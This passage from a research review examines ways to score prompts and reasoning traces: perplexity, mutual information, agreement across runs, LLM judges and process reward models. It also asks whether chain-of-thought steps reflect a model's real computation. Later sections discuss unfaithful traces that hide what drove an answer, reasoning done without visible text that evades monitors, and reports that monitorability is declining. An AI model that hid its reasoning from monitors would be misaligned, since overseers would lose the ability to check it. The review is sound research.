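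Small changes in wording had large effects on accuracy. On AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, the model OPT-175B scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Perplexity and accuracy were strongly correlated on that task (−0.77). But the correlation was −0.04 on judging grammar and +0.14 on classifying film reviews, and neither was statistically significant.

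Some of the effect came from punctuation. In a word-translation task, prompts that put the words in quotation marks had both lower perplexity and better results. Among those prompts alone, the correlation weakened to between −0.28 and −0.38. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) offers a check for such cases, which compares two prompts that differ in a few key words and calculates how much of the perplexity difference comes from those words.

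Gonen and colleagues also used perplexity to choose prompts. The three lowest-perplexity prompts for each task beat the handwritten ones by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom. Much of that gain comes from one news-classification task, and without it the averages fall to less than half a point for OPT and about 1 point for Bloom. On a different task, AG News, the low-perplexity prompts scored 12.5 points below the handwritten ones with Bloom.

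None of the tasks required multi-step reasoning, and the researchers considered only prompts that already described the task. Perplexity would be a poor guide without that restriction. For example, "Don't think. Just feel." is made of common phrases, but Kojima and colleagues found that adding it to a prompt worked barely better than adding nothing.

### Whether answers depend on the question

A good prompt should make the model confident about each question without pushing it towards the same answer every time. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, measured both properties with mutual information:

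I = H(average of P(Y | x) over questions) − average of H(P(Y | x)) over questions.

P(Y | x) is the model's distribution over answers to question x under the prompt, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The table applies the formula to yes-or-no questions, half of which have "yes" as the correct answer. Accuracy is calculated on the assumption that the model gives its more likely answer and guesses when both answers are equally likely.

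| Prompt's effect | P(yes) when yes is right | P(yes) when no is right | Mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 100% |
| Always favours yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 50% |
| Always unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Confident and reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0% |

The formula correctly gives no credit for bias or indecision, but it cannot distinguish a perfect prompt from one that reverses every answer.

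Total reversals are rare in practice. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 prompt templates for each of eight datasets and chose the one with the most mutual information. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method achieved on average 90% of the accuracy gain possible from switching from an average template to the best one. It found the best template on three datasets. It was less reliable with smaller models, and the researchers warn that high mutual information does not guarantee high accuracy.

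*Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023) compared methods of this kind on 13 tasks and found that they were all variants of mutual information. New combinations raised the chosen prompt's performance from 87.79% to 94.98% of the best prompt's, and correcting for the model's bias towards certain answers raised it to 96.85%. This measure gives higher percentages than the one behind Sorensen and colleagues' 90%, which is the share of the gap between the average prompt and the best that the chosen prompt closes. If the average prompt scores 60% and the best 80%, a prompt that scores 70% closes 50% of the gap but has 87.5% of the best prompt's performance.

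Sorensen and colleagues used answers that one token could identify, so a single pass through the model gave the whole distribution over answers. With a chain-of-thought prompt, this distribution is harder to estimate because the answer depends on the trace, so several traces must be sampled for each question.

The other difficulty is that answers vary widely across mathematics problems. If no two of N questions share any of the answers the model might give, the answer identifies the question, and the mutual information is log N however uncertain or wrong the model is. Real answers overlap somewhat, but the score will still separate prompts less well than it does on yes-or-no questions.

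### How likely the right answer is

With an answer key, one can measure how much probability the model gives to the right answer. For an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the average negative log-likelihood is

−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | question, prompt, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

and lower is better. If one prompt gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.37. If another gives them 0.9 each, it is 0.11. A model that always picks its likeliest token would be right with either prompt, so accuracy would miss the difference.

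The calculation takes one pass and no sampled output. But if the answer comes straight after the prompt, the score reflects how well the model answers without reasoning, so a prompt that helps only through the reasoning trace may not score any higher.

*PMPO* (Probabilistic Metric Prompt Optimization; Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem on two mathematics datasets by scoring full worked solutions instead of bare answers. The method adds up the negative log-likelihoods of all the tokens in each reference solution and averages the totals over the training examples. It also masks parts of the prompt one at a time. If masking a sentence makes the reference solutions less likely, the sentence was probably helping. A language model then rewrites the prompt to address the examples with the worst scores, and the search keeps the best version.

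With Qwen2.5-14B, PMPO averaged 80.6% on 23 varied reasoning tasks, compared with 78.0% for the next best method and 75.2% for an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. On two mathematics benchmarks, it led by only about one question each. PMPO scored 94.0% on GSM8K, compared with 93.9% for the earlier optimiser APE, and 84.6% on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

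Zhao and colleagues argue that training on worked solutions also improves the intermediate steps, but for mathematics they report only final-answer accuracy. Scoring by likelihood favors solutions that resemble the reference, so a valid solution that takes another route may score low. The method also needs the model's probabilities for text it didn't generate, which most commercial services don't provide.

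### Agreement across runs

Agreement can be measured from repeated runs alone, without an answer key or token probabilities. The simplest measure is the chance that two runs give the same answer. If eight of ten runs give the answer 12 and two give 15, then 29 of the 45 possible pairs agree, for a score of 0.64.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing How to Edit*, used a version that compares whole outputs. They turned each output into a vector v that represents its meaning, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of N runs:

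S = (2 / (N(N − 1))) Σ_{i<j} cos(v_i, v_j).

This score falls when two traces reach the same answer by different methods, and it may stay high when two similar traces end in different numbers.

A few runs can miss rare failures. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten runs will show no failure. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured this on a safety benchmark, where each prompt is a request and a failure is an unsafe reply. Of the prompts with no failures in five runs, 16.0% produced at least one in 150 runs with a Qwen model, and 3.8% with a Gemma model.

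| Measure | Answer key | Repeated runs | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt perplexity | No | No | Yes |
| Mutual information | No | Only if the model reasons first | Only for direct answers |
| Likelihood of the right answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agreement across runs | No | Yes | No |

### Predicting success from the text

Search methods such as APE and GEPA have to run the target model with every candidate prompt. Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*, tried to avoid those runs by using results from earlier ones. Testing several prompts on a benchmark already produces a record of which prompt succeeded on which question. Their method, Prompt-OIRL, trains a small model on such records to predict whether a given prompt will produce a right answer to a given question.

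Training uses the same loss as an outcome reward model, but the predictor's input is only the question and the prompt, not a solution. For a new question, a language model writes several candidate prompts, and Prompt-OIRL picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Only training requires an answer key. Because the records come from a particular model, the predictor may not suit other models.

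Chen and colleagues built a larger predictor of this kind. They gathered 11,530 prompts for questions on subjects such as logic, law, sport and graduate-level science. Some were standard templates, including "Let's think step by step", and others came from a language model that wrote new prompts or combined old ones. They used Llama-3-8B to run each prompt ten times on its question.

The researchers started with eight measures and kept the four that best predicted whether accuracy would exceed 50%:

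- the likelihood of the right answer;
- agreement across runs;
- mutual information, which here means how much the prompt reduces uncertainty about the answer to one question;
- query entropy, the uncertainty of the model's answers when it gets the question without a prompt.

They then trained another copy of Llama to predict these measures, and whether accuracy would exceed 50%, from the text of the question and prompt. It was right about accuracy for 83.7% of the validation prompts. A model like Prompt-OIRL's was right for 69% on the same data, even though it was given the true values of the measures.

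The 83.7% figure is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many prompts passed the 50% mark. If 80% of them did, predicting success every time would be right 80% of the time. The actual share was probably lower. Without an added prompt, Llama scored between 55% and 68% on five of the test sets and 28% on the science questions. If prompts passed at similar rates, guessing from the test set alone could be right about 64% of the time.

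Much of the remaining advantage could come from recognising hard questions. Query entropy received the largest weight of the four measures, at 32.7%, but it is the same for every prompt on a given question, so it can't help choose between them. The data included several prompts per question, and Chen and colleagues describe the split only as 80% of samples for training and 20% for validation. If the same questions appear in both sets, the evaluator could have learned which ones Llama tends to get wrong. A more relevant test would measure how often the evaluator scores the better of two prompts higher on a new question.

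The labels are also noisy near the cutoff. A prompt with a true accuracy of 60% gets at least six right answers in ten runs only 63% of the time.

Chen and colleagues kept two datasets out of training, MedQA (medical exam questions) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems). For these, they report results only for prompt rewriting guided by the evaluator. Accuracy rose by 5 or 6 points on MedQA with three models and by 5 points on MATH-500 with GPT-4o. Each dataset had about 100 test questions, so each gain is only five or six questions. The results suggest that the rewriting may help on new tasks, but they don't show how accurate the evaluator's predictions are on those tasks.

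### Language models as judges

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade prompts and responses directly. Their framework, *PEEM* (Prompt Engineering Evaluation Metrics), rates a prompt from 1 to 5 on clarity and structure, linguistic quality, and fairness. It rates the response on accuracy, coherence, relevance, objectivity, clarity and conciseness. The judge, usually GPT-4o-mini, also gives a written reason for each score.

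The accuracy rating had a rank correlation of about 0.97 with measured accuracy across 35 combinations of five models and seven benchmarks. This shows that the judge can tell strong results from weak ones across models and tasks, but not that it can rank prompts for one model. The judge also saw the correct answer, which makes rating accuracy much easier. Even so, it gave nearly the same average rating to Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K (4.35), where measured accuracy was 57.1%, and to GPT-4o-mini on a knowledge exam (4.39), where accuracy was 82.1%.

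Any value PEEM adds to accuracy has to come from its other ratings, because close agreement with accuracy can't show that it adds anything. In one example, John has 8 oranges, eats 3 and buys 10. The response "10 plus 5 is 15" is right, but the judge gave it 2 for coherence because it doesn't explain where the 5 came from. When three graduate students rated 210 responses, their coherence scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with PEEM's, which is moderate evidence that PEEM captures something people notice in a response.

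The students didn't rate the prompts, and the prompt criteria have little to do with reasoning. The instruction that ruined performance on the parity task was to write whether each letter is an *a* and then decide. It would probably score well on clarity, grammar and fairness.

Tests with deliberately damaged prompts are hard to interpret. In the paper's summary, misleading, contradictory and incomplete prompts lowered both the prompt and response scores. But in the breakdown by benchmark, response scores barely changed on the five reasoning sets, even though the damage had removed numbers needed to solve some of the problems. The benchmark results also don't average to the figures in the summary. Jailbreak prompts, which told the model to ignore its task, raised the average prompt score by 0.73 and lowered the response score by 0.93, but on the reasoning sets they lowered both scores.

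Hong and colleagues also used PEEM's feedback to rewrite prompts over up to four rounds. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 11.7 points, but this matches the gap between PEEM's final GSM8K score and the score of PRewrite, an earlier optimiser that used a different model.

| Accuracy (%) | AG News | SST-2 (film reviews) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRewrite, starting prompt | 76.9 | 96.3 | 29.9 |
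| PRewrite, best version | 85.2 | 96.6 | 53.6 |
| PEEM, starting prompt | 59.0 | 73.9 | 57.1 |
| PEEM, rewritten with scores and reasons | 83.9 | 92.2 | 65.3 |

PEEM gained 8.2 points on GSM8K, while PRewrite gained 23.7 from a much lower starting score. PEEM gained more on the two classification tasks, but its final scores were lower than PRewrite's on both. With scores but no written reasons, PEEM gained only 1.7 points on GSM8K, so the written reasons seem to account for most of the gain there.

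Those explanations may also have leaked answers. In the oranges example, the judge's reason includes "The final result (15) is correct", and the rewriting model receives such reasons as feedback. The rewritten question doesn't contain the answer there, but the paper describes no safeguard against such leaks. A fair test would rewrite prompts using one set of questions and measure accuracy on another.

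### When a model repeats the same mistake

Most of these measures count confidence or consistency as a good sign, so they fail when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose two prompts each get ten runs on the cafeteria problem, whose answer is 9. With prompt A, the model answers 9 seven times and gives three different wrong answers. With prompt B, it answers 27 every time. Agreement between pairs of runs is 0.47 for A and 1 for B. The version of mutual information that Chen and colleagues use would also score B higher, because B leaves no uncertainty about the answer. The likelihood of the right answer would probably score A higher, but only because that measure uses the answer key.

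*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats across samples. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their repeated errors stayed about as common or became more common. Repeated errors therefore probably make up a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes, which would make agreement between samples less useful for finding those mistakes. All four types of error detector in the study performed poorly on repeated errors.

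The other scores have related problems. Perplexity doesn't depend on the answers. Prompt-OIRL and Chen and colleagues' evaluator learn from marked answers, so they could learn which questions produce the same mistake every time, but probably only among questions like those in their training data. A judge such as PEEM's can compare a response with the right answer if it has one, but otherwise it has to work out the answer itself and may make the same mistake.

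A second model can help catch repeated errors, because different models often repeat different ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that a probe caught many more repeated errors when it also used another model's hidden states. Comparing the two models' answers would be simpler, but it would miss any mistake they share. A more direct check is to run each prompt on a small set of questions with known answers and measure how often the model is right when all its runs agree. If it is right 95% of the time with one prompt and 80% with another, scoring by agreement will overrate the second.

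## Whether the written steps carry the computation

On the cafeteria problem, a model writes 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9. It may have needed the written 3 to compute the 9, or it may have computed the 9 early and written the steps because the prompt asked for them. If it needed the 3, a process reward model (PRM) that grades the subtraction checks part of what produced the answer. If it didn't, the subtraction could have been wrong without changing the answer, so the grade describes only the text.

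Scores for hidden states add the most information when the written steps leave out part of the computation. If the steps included all of it, a careful reader could learn the same things from the trace.

### Three hypotheses

Wenshuo Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three hypotheses about what mainly carries multi-step reasoning.

| Carrier | What the hypothesis predicts |
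|---|---|
| Written text | Changing what a step means should affect the answer more than any other change, and the model should not commit to a result before writing it |
| Hidden states | The model should often commit to results before writing them, and changing its hidden states should change its answers even when the text is missing or misleading |
| Serial computation | Any method that adds the same amount of computation should bring about the same gain |

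The hidden-state hypothesis covers only the states that hold intermediate results, which may be spread over many layers and positions.

Accuracy gains from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting don't show that the written steps carry the computation, because a prompt that adds steps also adds computation. The best evidence that written steps can carry it comes from systems that force the answer to depend on the text. In some of these, the model translates a question into formal statements and a separate program solves them, so a false statement can directly produce a wrong answer. Free-form traces are not built this way, so the model's answer may not depend on what they say.

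Wang cites three kinds of evidence for the serial-computation explanation: theorems on written steps, gains from searching over many attempts, and the filler-token experiments. But a count of operations doesn't explain why particular internal features matter so much. In one study Wang cites, changing a few of these features improved reasoning without a chain-of-thought prompt, and in larger models the gain approached that of chain-of-thought prompting. Wang also warns that "more computation helped" can explain almost any gain after the fact.

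That study and two other kinds of evidence support the view that hidden states carry the computation. Probes can predict whether an answer will be right before the model has written the relevant reasoning. Researchers have also trained models to feed their last hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a written token. On tasks that require backtracking, these models did better than those using a standard chain of thought.

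Wang concludes that researchers should study hidden states by default. They should prioritize the text when a task makes the steps part of the solution, and computation when search matters most. Wang would weaken this default if experiments with matched computation repeatedly showed that editing the text had more effect than editing the states, or that extra computation alone gave the same gains.

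### Does the evidence support that default?

Many of the cited studies change text, hidden states and computation together, as Wang acknowledges. An appendix grades a sample of them, and no study on the hidden-state side gets more than a medium grade. The hidden-state studies that hold computation roughly constant are probe studies, which show what a researcher can read from the states but not what the model uses. Studies that change the states often change the amount of computation too. For example, feeding a hidden state back into the model gives it extra passes through its layers.

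A transformer can use its own text only by turning it into hidden states, so an experiment that disables a hidden state may remove information that came from the written steps. A better experiment would test whether a result had to pass through a written token to reach the answer.

Wang proposes a design with six conditions to separate the three carriers. Take the problem about 7 boxes of 12 pens with 15 given away, where the trace contains the product 84. The conditions could be:

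1. Leave the run alone.
2. Change 84 to 74 in the text.
3. Make an equally long change to the text that leaves its meaning intact.
4. Replace the hidden states that hold the product.
5. Replace the same states with irrelevant ones.
6. Add the same amount of computation without touching either.

The text matters if the false product changes the answer much more than the harmless edit does, and the states matter if replacing the product's states has more effect than inserting irrelevant ones. If the extra computation has most of the same effect, neither the text nor the states have a special role.

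Wang compared the best text-based, state-based and computation-based methods on three models at the same estimated cost. The table gives the results on four public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Special set-up | Best type of method | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (a corrected GSM8K) | None | Hidden states | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA | The system must follow a written search plan | Text | 2.3 |
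| MATH, 500 problems | A verifier ranks many attempts | Computation | 3.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | The code runs, and a search ranks attempts | No clear winner | 0.6 |

Every result matches the category Wang assigned to the benchmark. But hidden states did best on only one of the four benchmarks, and the special set-ups probably determined the results on the others. Whether hidden states are the right default depends on how many real tasks resemble grade-school arithmetic with no special set-up. Their lead on that arithmetic benchmark is also small. With about 1,200 questions and accuracy near 89%, the gap between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Still, all three models agree, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

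Wang's most direct test compared corrupting the text while preserving selected hidden states with disabling those states while preserving the text. Corrupting the text lowered scores by 4.9 points less than disabling the states on GSM8K-Platinum, but by 1.9 points more on HotpotQA. The GSM8K-Platinum result is hard to interpret because the preserved states may have contained information from the original text.

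The timing evidence is also mixed. On GSM8K-Platinum, a readout of Qwen3-8B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.69 at the end of the prompt and 0.84 just before the answer. The early figure may mostly reflect the question's difficulty, as in other probe studies, and the later rise would be expected if writing the steps helped. Wang argues well that hidden states affect answers and that the text isn't always necessary, but less convincingly that hidden states are the main carrier of the computation in most tasks.

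### Planted hints

Another way to test a trace is to influence the model's answer and see whether the trace mentions the influence. This measures *faithfulness*, or how closely a trace reflects what produced the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether a model's written steps mention cues that bias its answer. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). Such cues lowered the accuracy of two early chatbots by as much as 36 points across 13 tasks. The written steps gave reasons for the cued answers but almost never mentioned the cue.

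Chen, Benton and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning-trained models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

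These results are strong evidence that a trace can leave out the reason for an answer. They are weaker evidence about whether a model relies on its written steps in long calculations, because a hint supplies an answer and makes the calculation unnecessary. A model might also fail to mention the hint but still use its written steps to check the hinted option.

*Chain-of-thought monitorability* is the extent to which someone can predict facts about a model's behaviour from its trace. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions of influence, such as why a model gave an answer, from questions of process, such as whether it used a certain theorem. Hint experiments test influence, while a process reward model (PRM) grades the steps as a process. A PRM could therefore correctly approve every step of an argument that the model wrote only because a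 hint had pointed it to the conclusion.

### Editing the steps

Editing a trace tests the process more directly. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found that the models often ignored them. However, a model may have ignored a mistake either because it wasn't relying on that step or because it noticed the mistake and silently corrected it.

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) tested which features of a finished trace help a model answer. They had one model write the reasoning, then gave it, intact or altered, to a model that chose the final answer. In some set-ups, the same model did both. The table gives the accuracy for one set-up with 1,500 examples.

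| Reasoning supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Full trace | 84.2% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Groups of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% |

The same pattern held across eight combinations of models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. On open-ended mathematics, the model sometimes needed slightly longer groups of words.

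Several controls rule out simple explanations. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little or no difference, so the model was not just copying a conclusion. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit. When Wang and Wei replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time.

The text clearly matters here, since removing it lowered the score by 34 points. But the steps didn't have to be in order for the answering model to use them. In the cafeteria trace, "3 + 6 = 9" is just as useful if it appears before "23 − 20 = 3". This fits the idea that a trace stores intermediate results for later use.

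Order may still matter when a model writes the trace. The shuffled sentences came from reasoning that a model had already written in order, and the model may have needed the 3 before it could add the 6. The experiment does show that an incoherent trace can still be useful. A judge of coherence should give the shuffled trace a low mark, even though it led to almost as many right answers as the ordered one.

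### Testing the links between steps

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses altered steps to score traces. Model judges have a known tendency to approve of their own reasoning, so FACT-E has the judge compare two continuations instead of grading one.

The method cuts a trace after a step and has the model continue from there with a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. A model then picks the better of this continuation and the original. In one example, a right triangle has sin D = 0.7 and a side of 7 opposite D. The original continuation finds a hypotenuse of 10 and a remaining side of √51. The altered one treats the remaining side as the hypotenuse and gives 10.

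For a trace of L steps and a set of E error types, the step score is

F = (number of comparisons the original wins) / (E × (L − 1)).

A five-step trace can be cut in four places. With three types of error at each cut, there are 12 comparisons, and if the original wins nine, F is 0.75. The model also judges several times whether the trace leads to the right answer. The second score, C, is its average probability of "yes", with a "no" counted as zero. The final score is F × C, so if C is 0.9, the trace scores 0.675.

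FACT-E can give a trace a lower score for weak reasoning even when the answer is right. One trace about raising 1 to an enormous power included an irrelevant rule about raising a number to the power of 0. It scored only 0.596, although its answer was right.

The researchers also used FACT-E to choose among several traces for each question. With GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, the full version reached 86.6%, compared with 82.8% for a method based on agreement between samples. The percentages fit a test of 366 problems rather than the 500 the paper describes, so the lead would be 14 problems. On GSM8K, the full version scored 91.8% and the agreement method 92.8%, although a cheaper version of FACT-E reached 94.0%. Because the final score multiplies F by C, these accuracies don't show how much the step comparisons contributed.

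Sun and colleagues call F "intra-chain faithfulness", but they use the word differently from the hint studies because they alter the text that the judge reads, not the run that produced the answer. A model could choose an answer first, write a flawless justification afterwards, and still get a perfect score on F. FACT-E measures whether a model finds the steps sound and connected, which is closer to what a PRM measures than to faithfulness in the usual sense.

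### Reasoning that leaves no text

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) looked for computation that the output doesn't show. They had 13 frontier models answer immediately, with or without filler before the answer. The tasks were four-digit multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. Each test used 1,000 problems, and some models gained up to 13 points from filler. The filler was identical for every problem, so a reader could learn nothing from it about how a model solved a particular one.

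A gain this large is unlikely to come from trying many kinds of filler and reporting the best. If 17 kinds had no effect, the best one would typically appear to help by less than 3 points on 1,000 problems, purely by chance. Smaller gains are less convincing because this kind of selection could more easily explain them.

The researchers examined Qwen3-235B's hidden states to learn how filler affected its computation. On the variable-counting task, a list of animals helped much more as filler than Fibonacci numbers did. Copying hidden states from the first third or so of the layers in the animal-list run into the Fibonacci run recovered over 90% of the difference. A probe also predicted the right answer better from the animal list's hidden states than from those of the Fibonacci numbers. This suggests that information about the solution built up as the model processed the filler, although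 the model may not have used all the information the probe detected.

A change in accuracy after adding filler is only a rough measure of hidden reasoning, because filler can affect accuracy in other ways. On multiplication without worked examples, filler improved one model's accuracy even when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from drawing on any earlier text. That gain can't have come from working on the question at the filler positions. With some word lists as filler, a newer Qwen model's multiplication accuracy fell from about 91% to almost 0% because it abandoned the short answer format.

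A model can also reach its answer earlier than an ordinary trace shows. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026, cited in Baherwani et al.) found that a probe could read the final answer from hidden states far earlier than a monitor could detect it from the text. The later steps may then be a display of reasoning about an answer the model has already chosen, or they may be a real check that happens to confirm it.

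### Tasks that need written steps

One objection to this evidence is that most of it comes from tasks a model can do without writing much. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning is an imperfect but promising way to oversee it. Baherwani and colleagues summarise their argument as saying that a trace may be unfaithful in simple settings, but that complex problems often require a model to put its reasoning into words.

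The theory of serial computation supports the view that the written steps carry the computation in long chains of dependent calculations. Greenblatt's tests on competition problems also support it, since filler gave only a small part of the gain that written reasoning gave.

Wang also cites a 2025 safety study by Emmons and colleagues, which found that written reasoning is more revealing when a harmful act requires complex step-by-step computation than when the model can justify the act afterwards.

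This reply is limited because a model may need to write down some of its reasoning without needing to write everything a reader wants to know. For instance, it might have to record an intermediate total but could still leave out why it preferred one method or conclusion. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* distinguishes several levels of necessity instead of dividing reasoning into necessary and unnecessary. The reply supports using a PRM more strongly for calculations the model had to write down than for the explanations around them.

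### The range of such tasks is shrinking

A task that requires written steps for one model may not require them for a stronger one. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in its summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

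One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without visible working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of problem difficulty and cover only mathematics.

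Part of the explanation may lie in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models whose base model has lower perplexity are better at reasoning without a written chain. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation. If the relationship holds, ordinary progress in pretraining will make written steps less necessary, even if no developer intends it.

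OpenAI also found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without text. One such design could be the looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers several times. Each loop adds serial computation without producing a token, so the model can compute more before it needs written steps. According to a press report that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra uses this design.

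Training can also make written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. This made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, including in models whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded. How much a trace reveals therefore depends partly on training, so a result from one model may not hold for its successor.

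### What a prompt score should claim to measure

Prompting a model to write steps that look sound is a different goal from prompting it to compute soundly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly distinguishes *plausibility*, whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people, from faithfulness. A third quality, *utility*, is whether the explanation helps someone achieve a goal. Validity, which PRMs often target, is also distinct, because a plausible step can be false.

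In a hypothetical example, prompts A and B each produce 100 traces with right answers, and a PRM gives both sets an average score of 0.9. A researcher changes one intermediate number in every trace and lets the model continue. The final answer changes to match the false number in 70 of A's traces but only 15 of B's. A's answers depend much more on the written steps, a difference the PRM scores don't show.

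That doesn't make A the better prompt, because prompt B may have led the model to catch the false numbers, which would be a strength. The researcher should count corrections the model writes out separately and include harmless edits as a control. Even then, unwritten corrections would be hard to tell from hidden computation without looking at the model's internal states.

Which prompt is better also depends on how someone will use the traces. A student who wants a correct worked solution needs valid steps, whether or not those steps produced the model's answer. A high PRM score is evidence that the steps are valid. An auditor who wants to know why the model reached a decision needs a faithful trace, even if it exposes bad reasoning. To judge faithfulness, the auditor also needs a test that changes the steps or the hidden states and measures the effect on the answer.

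## Whether a score for reasoning traces can rank and improve prompts

Researchers have mostly tested step scorers and probes by using them to choose among several traces that answer the same question under the same prompt. Comparing prompts instead means averaging the scores of many traces under each prompt and checking which average is higher.

### How a perfect trace scorer can rank prompts wrongly

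Suppose prompt A leads to right answers 60% of the time and prompt B 80% of the time. The scores in this table are invented.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Score of right traces | Score of wrong traces | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| B | 80% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

Every correct trace scores higher than every incorrect one, even across the two prompts, so the AUROC is 1. Prompt A still has the higher average score, although its accuracy is 20 percentage points lower.

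If right traces average R and wrong traces average W, a prompt with accuracy q has an average score of

W + q(R − W).

If R and W were the same for every prompt, the average would rise with accuracy and the ranking would be correct. But in the example, A's wrong traces score twice as high as B's, which lifts A's average above B's despite A's lower accuracy. A's wrong traces may score higher because A asks for a textbook style that makes mistakes look tidy.

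Probes can fail in the same way. The prompt stays in context while the model writes, so a new prompt may shift all the hidden states by roughly the same vector. That shift would add the same amount to a linear probe's total for every trace. The traces would keep the same order, but adding 1 to the total moves a score of 0.5 to 0.73, so the prompt's average score could rise without any change in accuracy.

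Averaging reduces random errors. If the scores of single traces are typically off by 0.3 in random directions, the average of 1,000 traces is off by only about 0.01. A scorer that is too erratic to judge one trace may therefore still rank prompts well. But an error that favours one prompt stays the same size however many traces are averaged.

### The same problem in ranking chatbots and search engines

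Researchers who use language models to judge chatbots have studied a similar gap. A judge can be good at choosing the better of two replies but poor at ranking the chatbots that wrote them. *JuStRank* (2025), by Gera, Boni and colleagues, presents a benchmark for the ranking task. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of 48 judge set-ups in which a judge's quality on single verdicts could differ from its quality on rankings. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, by Gao, Liu and colleagues, lists three parts of such a ranking besides the choice of judge: the questions, the form of comparison, and the method of combining the verdicts.

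In document search, agreement on individual labels and agreement on system rankings can diverge in either direction. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) ranked search systems using several sources of relevance labels and compared each ranking with the one from official labels, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Labels from a simple measure of text similarity agreed poorly with the official labels on two of the test sets, but still ranked the systems with a τ above 0.85. Labels from a keyword-matching formula gave a negative τ, because the formula gave its highest scores to passages that keyword-based systems tend to find.

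Similarly, if a PRM's training traces share a particular layout, prompts that produce that layout may score higher than equally good prompts that don't. These studies concern other tasks, so they can't show how large the effect would be, but they do show that a test on single traces cannot replace a test on prompts.

### Combining step scores

Comparing traces with a PRM requires a rule for combining its step scores. The rule matters more for comparing prompts than for best-of-N, because a prompt can change how many steps the model splits its work into. The next table shows scores for a solution written in 10 steps or in 40, with every step scored 0.98. In the last column, the twentieth of the 40 steps is scored 0.1 instead.

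| Rule | 10 steps | 40 steps | 40 steps, one at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Lowest score | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Discounted sum | 6.4 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

The product nearly halves when the solution has 40 steps. That drop would be correct if the longer solution had four times as many chances to go wrong. But if it only splits the same reasoning into smaller steps, each step should be less likely to contain an error, and a well-calibrated PRM would give it about 0.995. Forty such scores multiply to 0.82, the same as before. The penalty comes from giving a small step the same score as a large one, so a prompt that asks for one operation per line could score lower than a prompt that asks for a short solution, even if the reasoning is identical.

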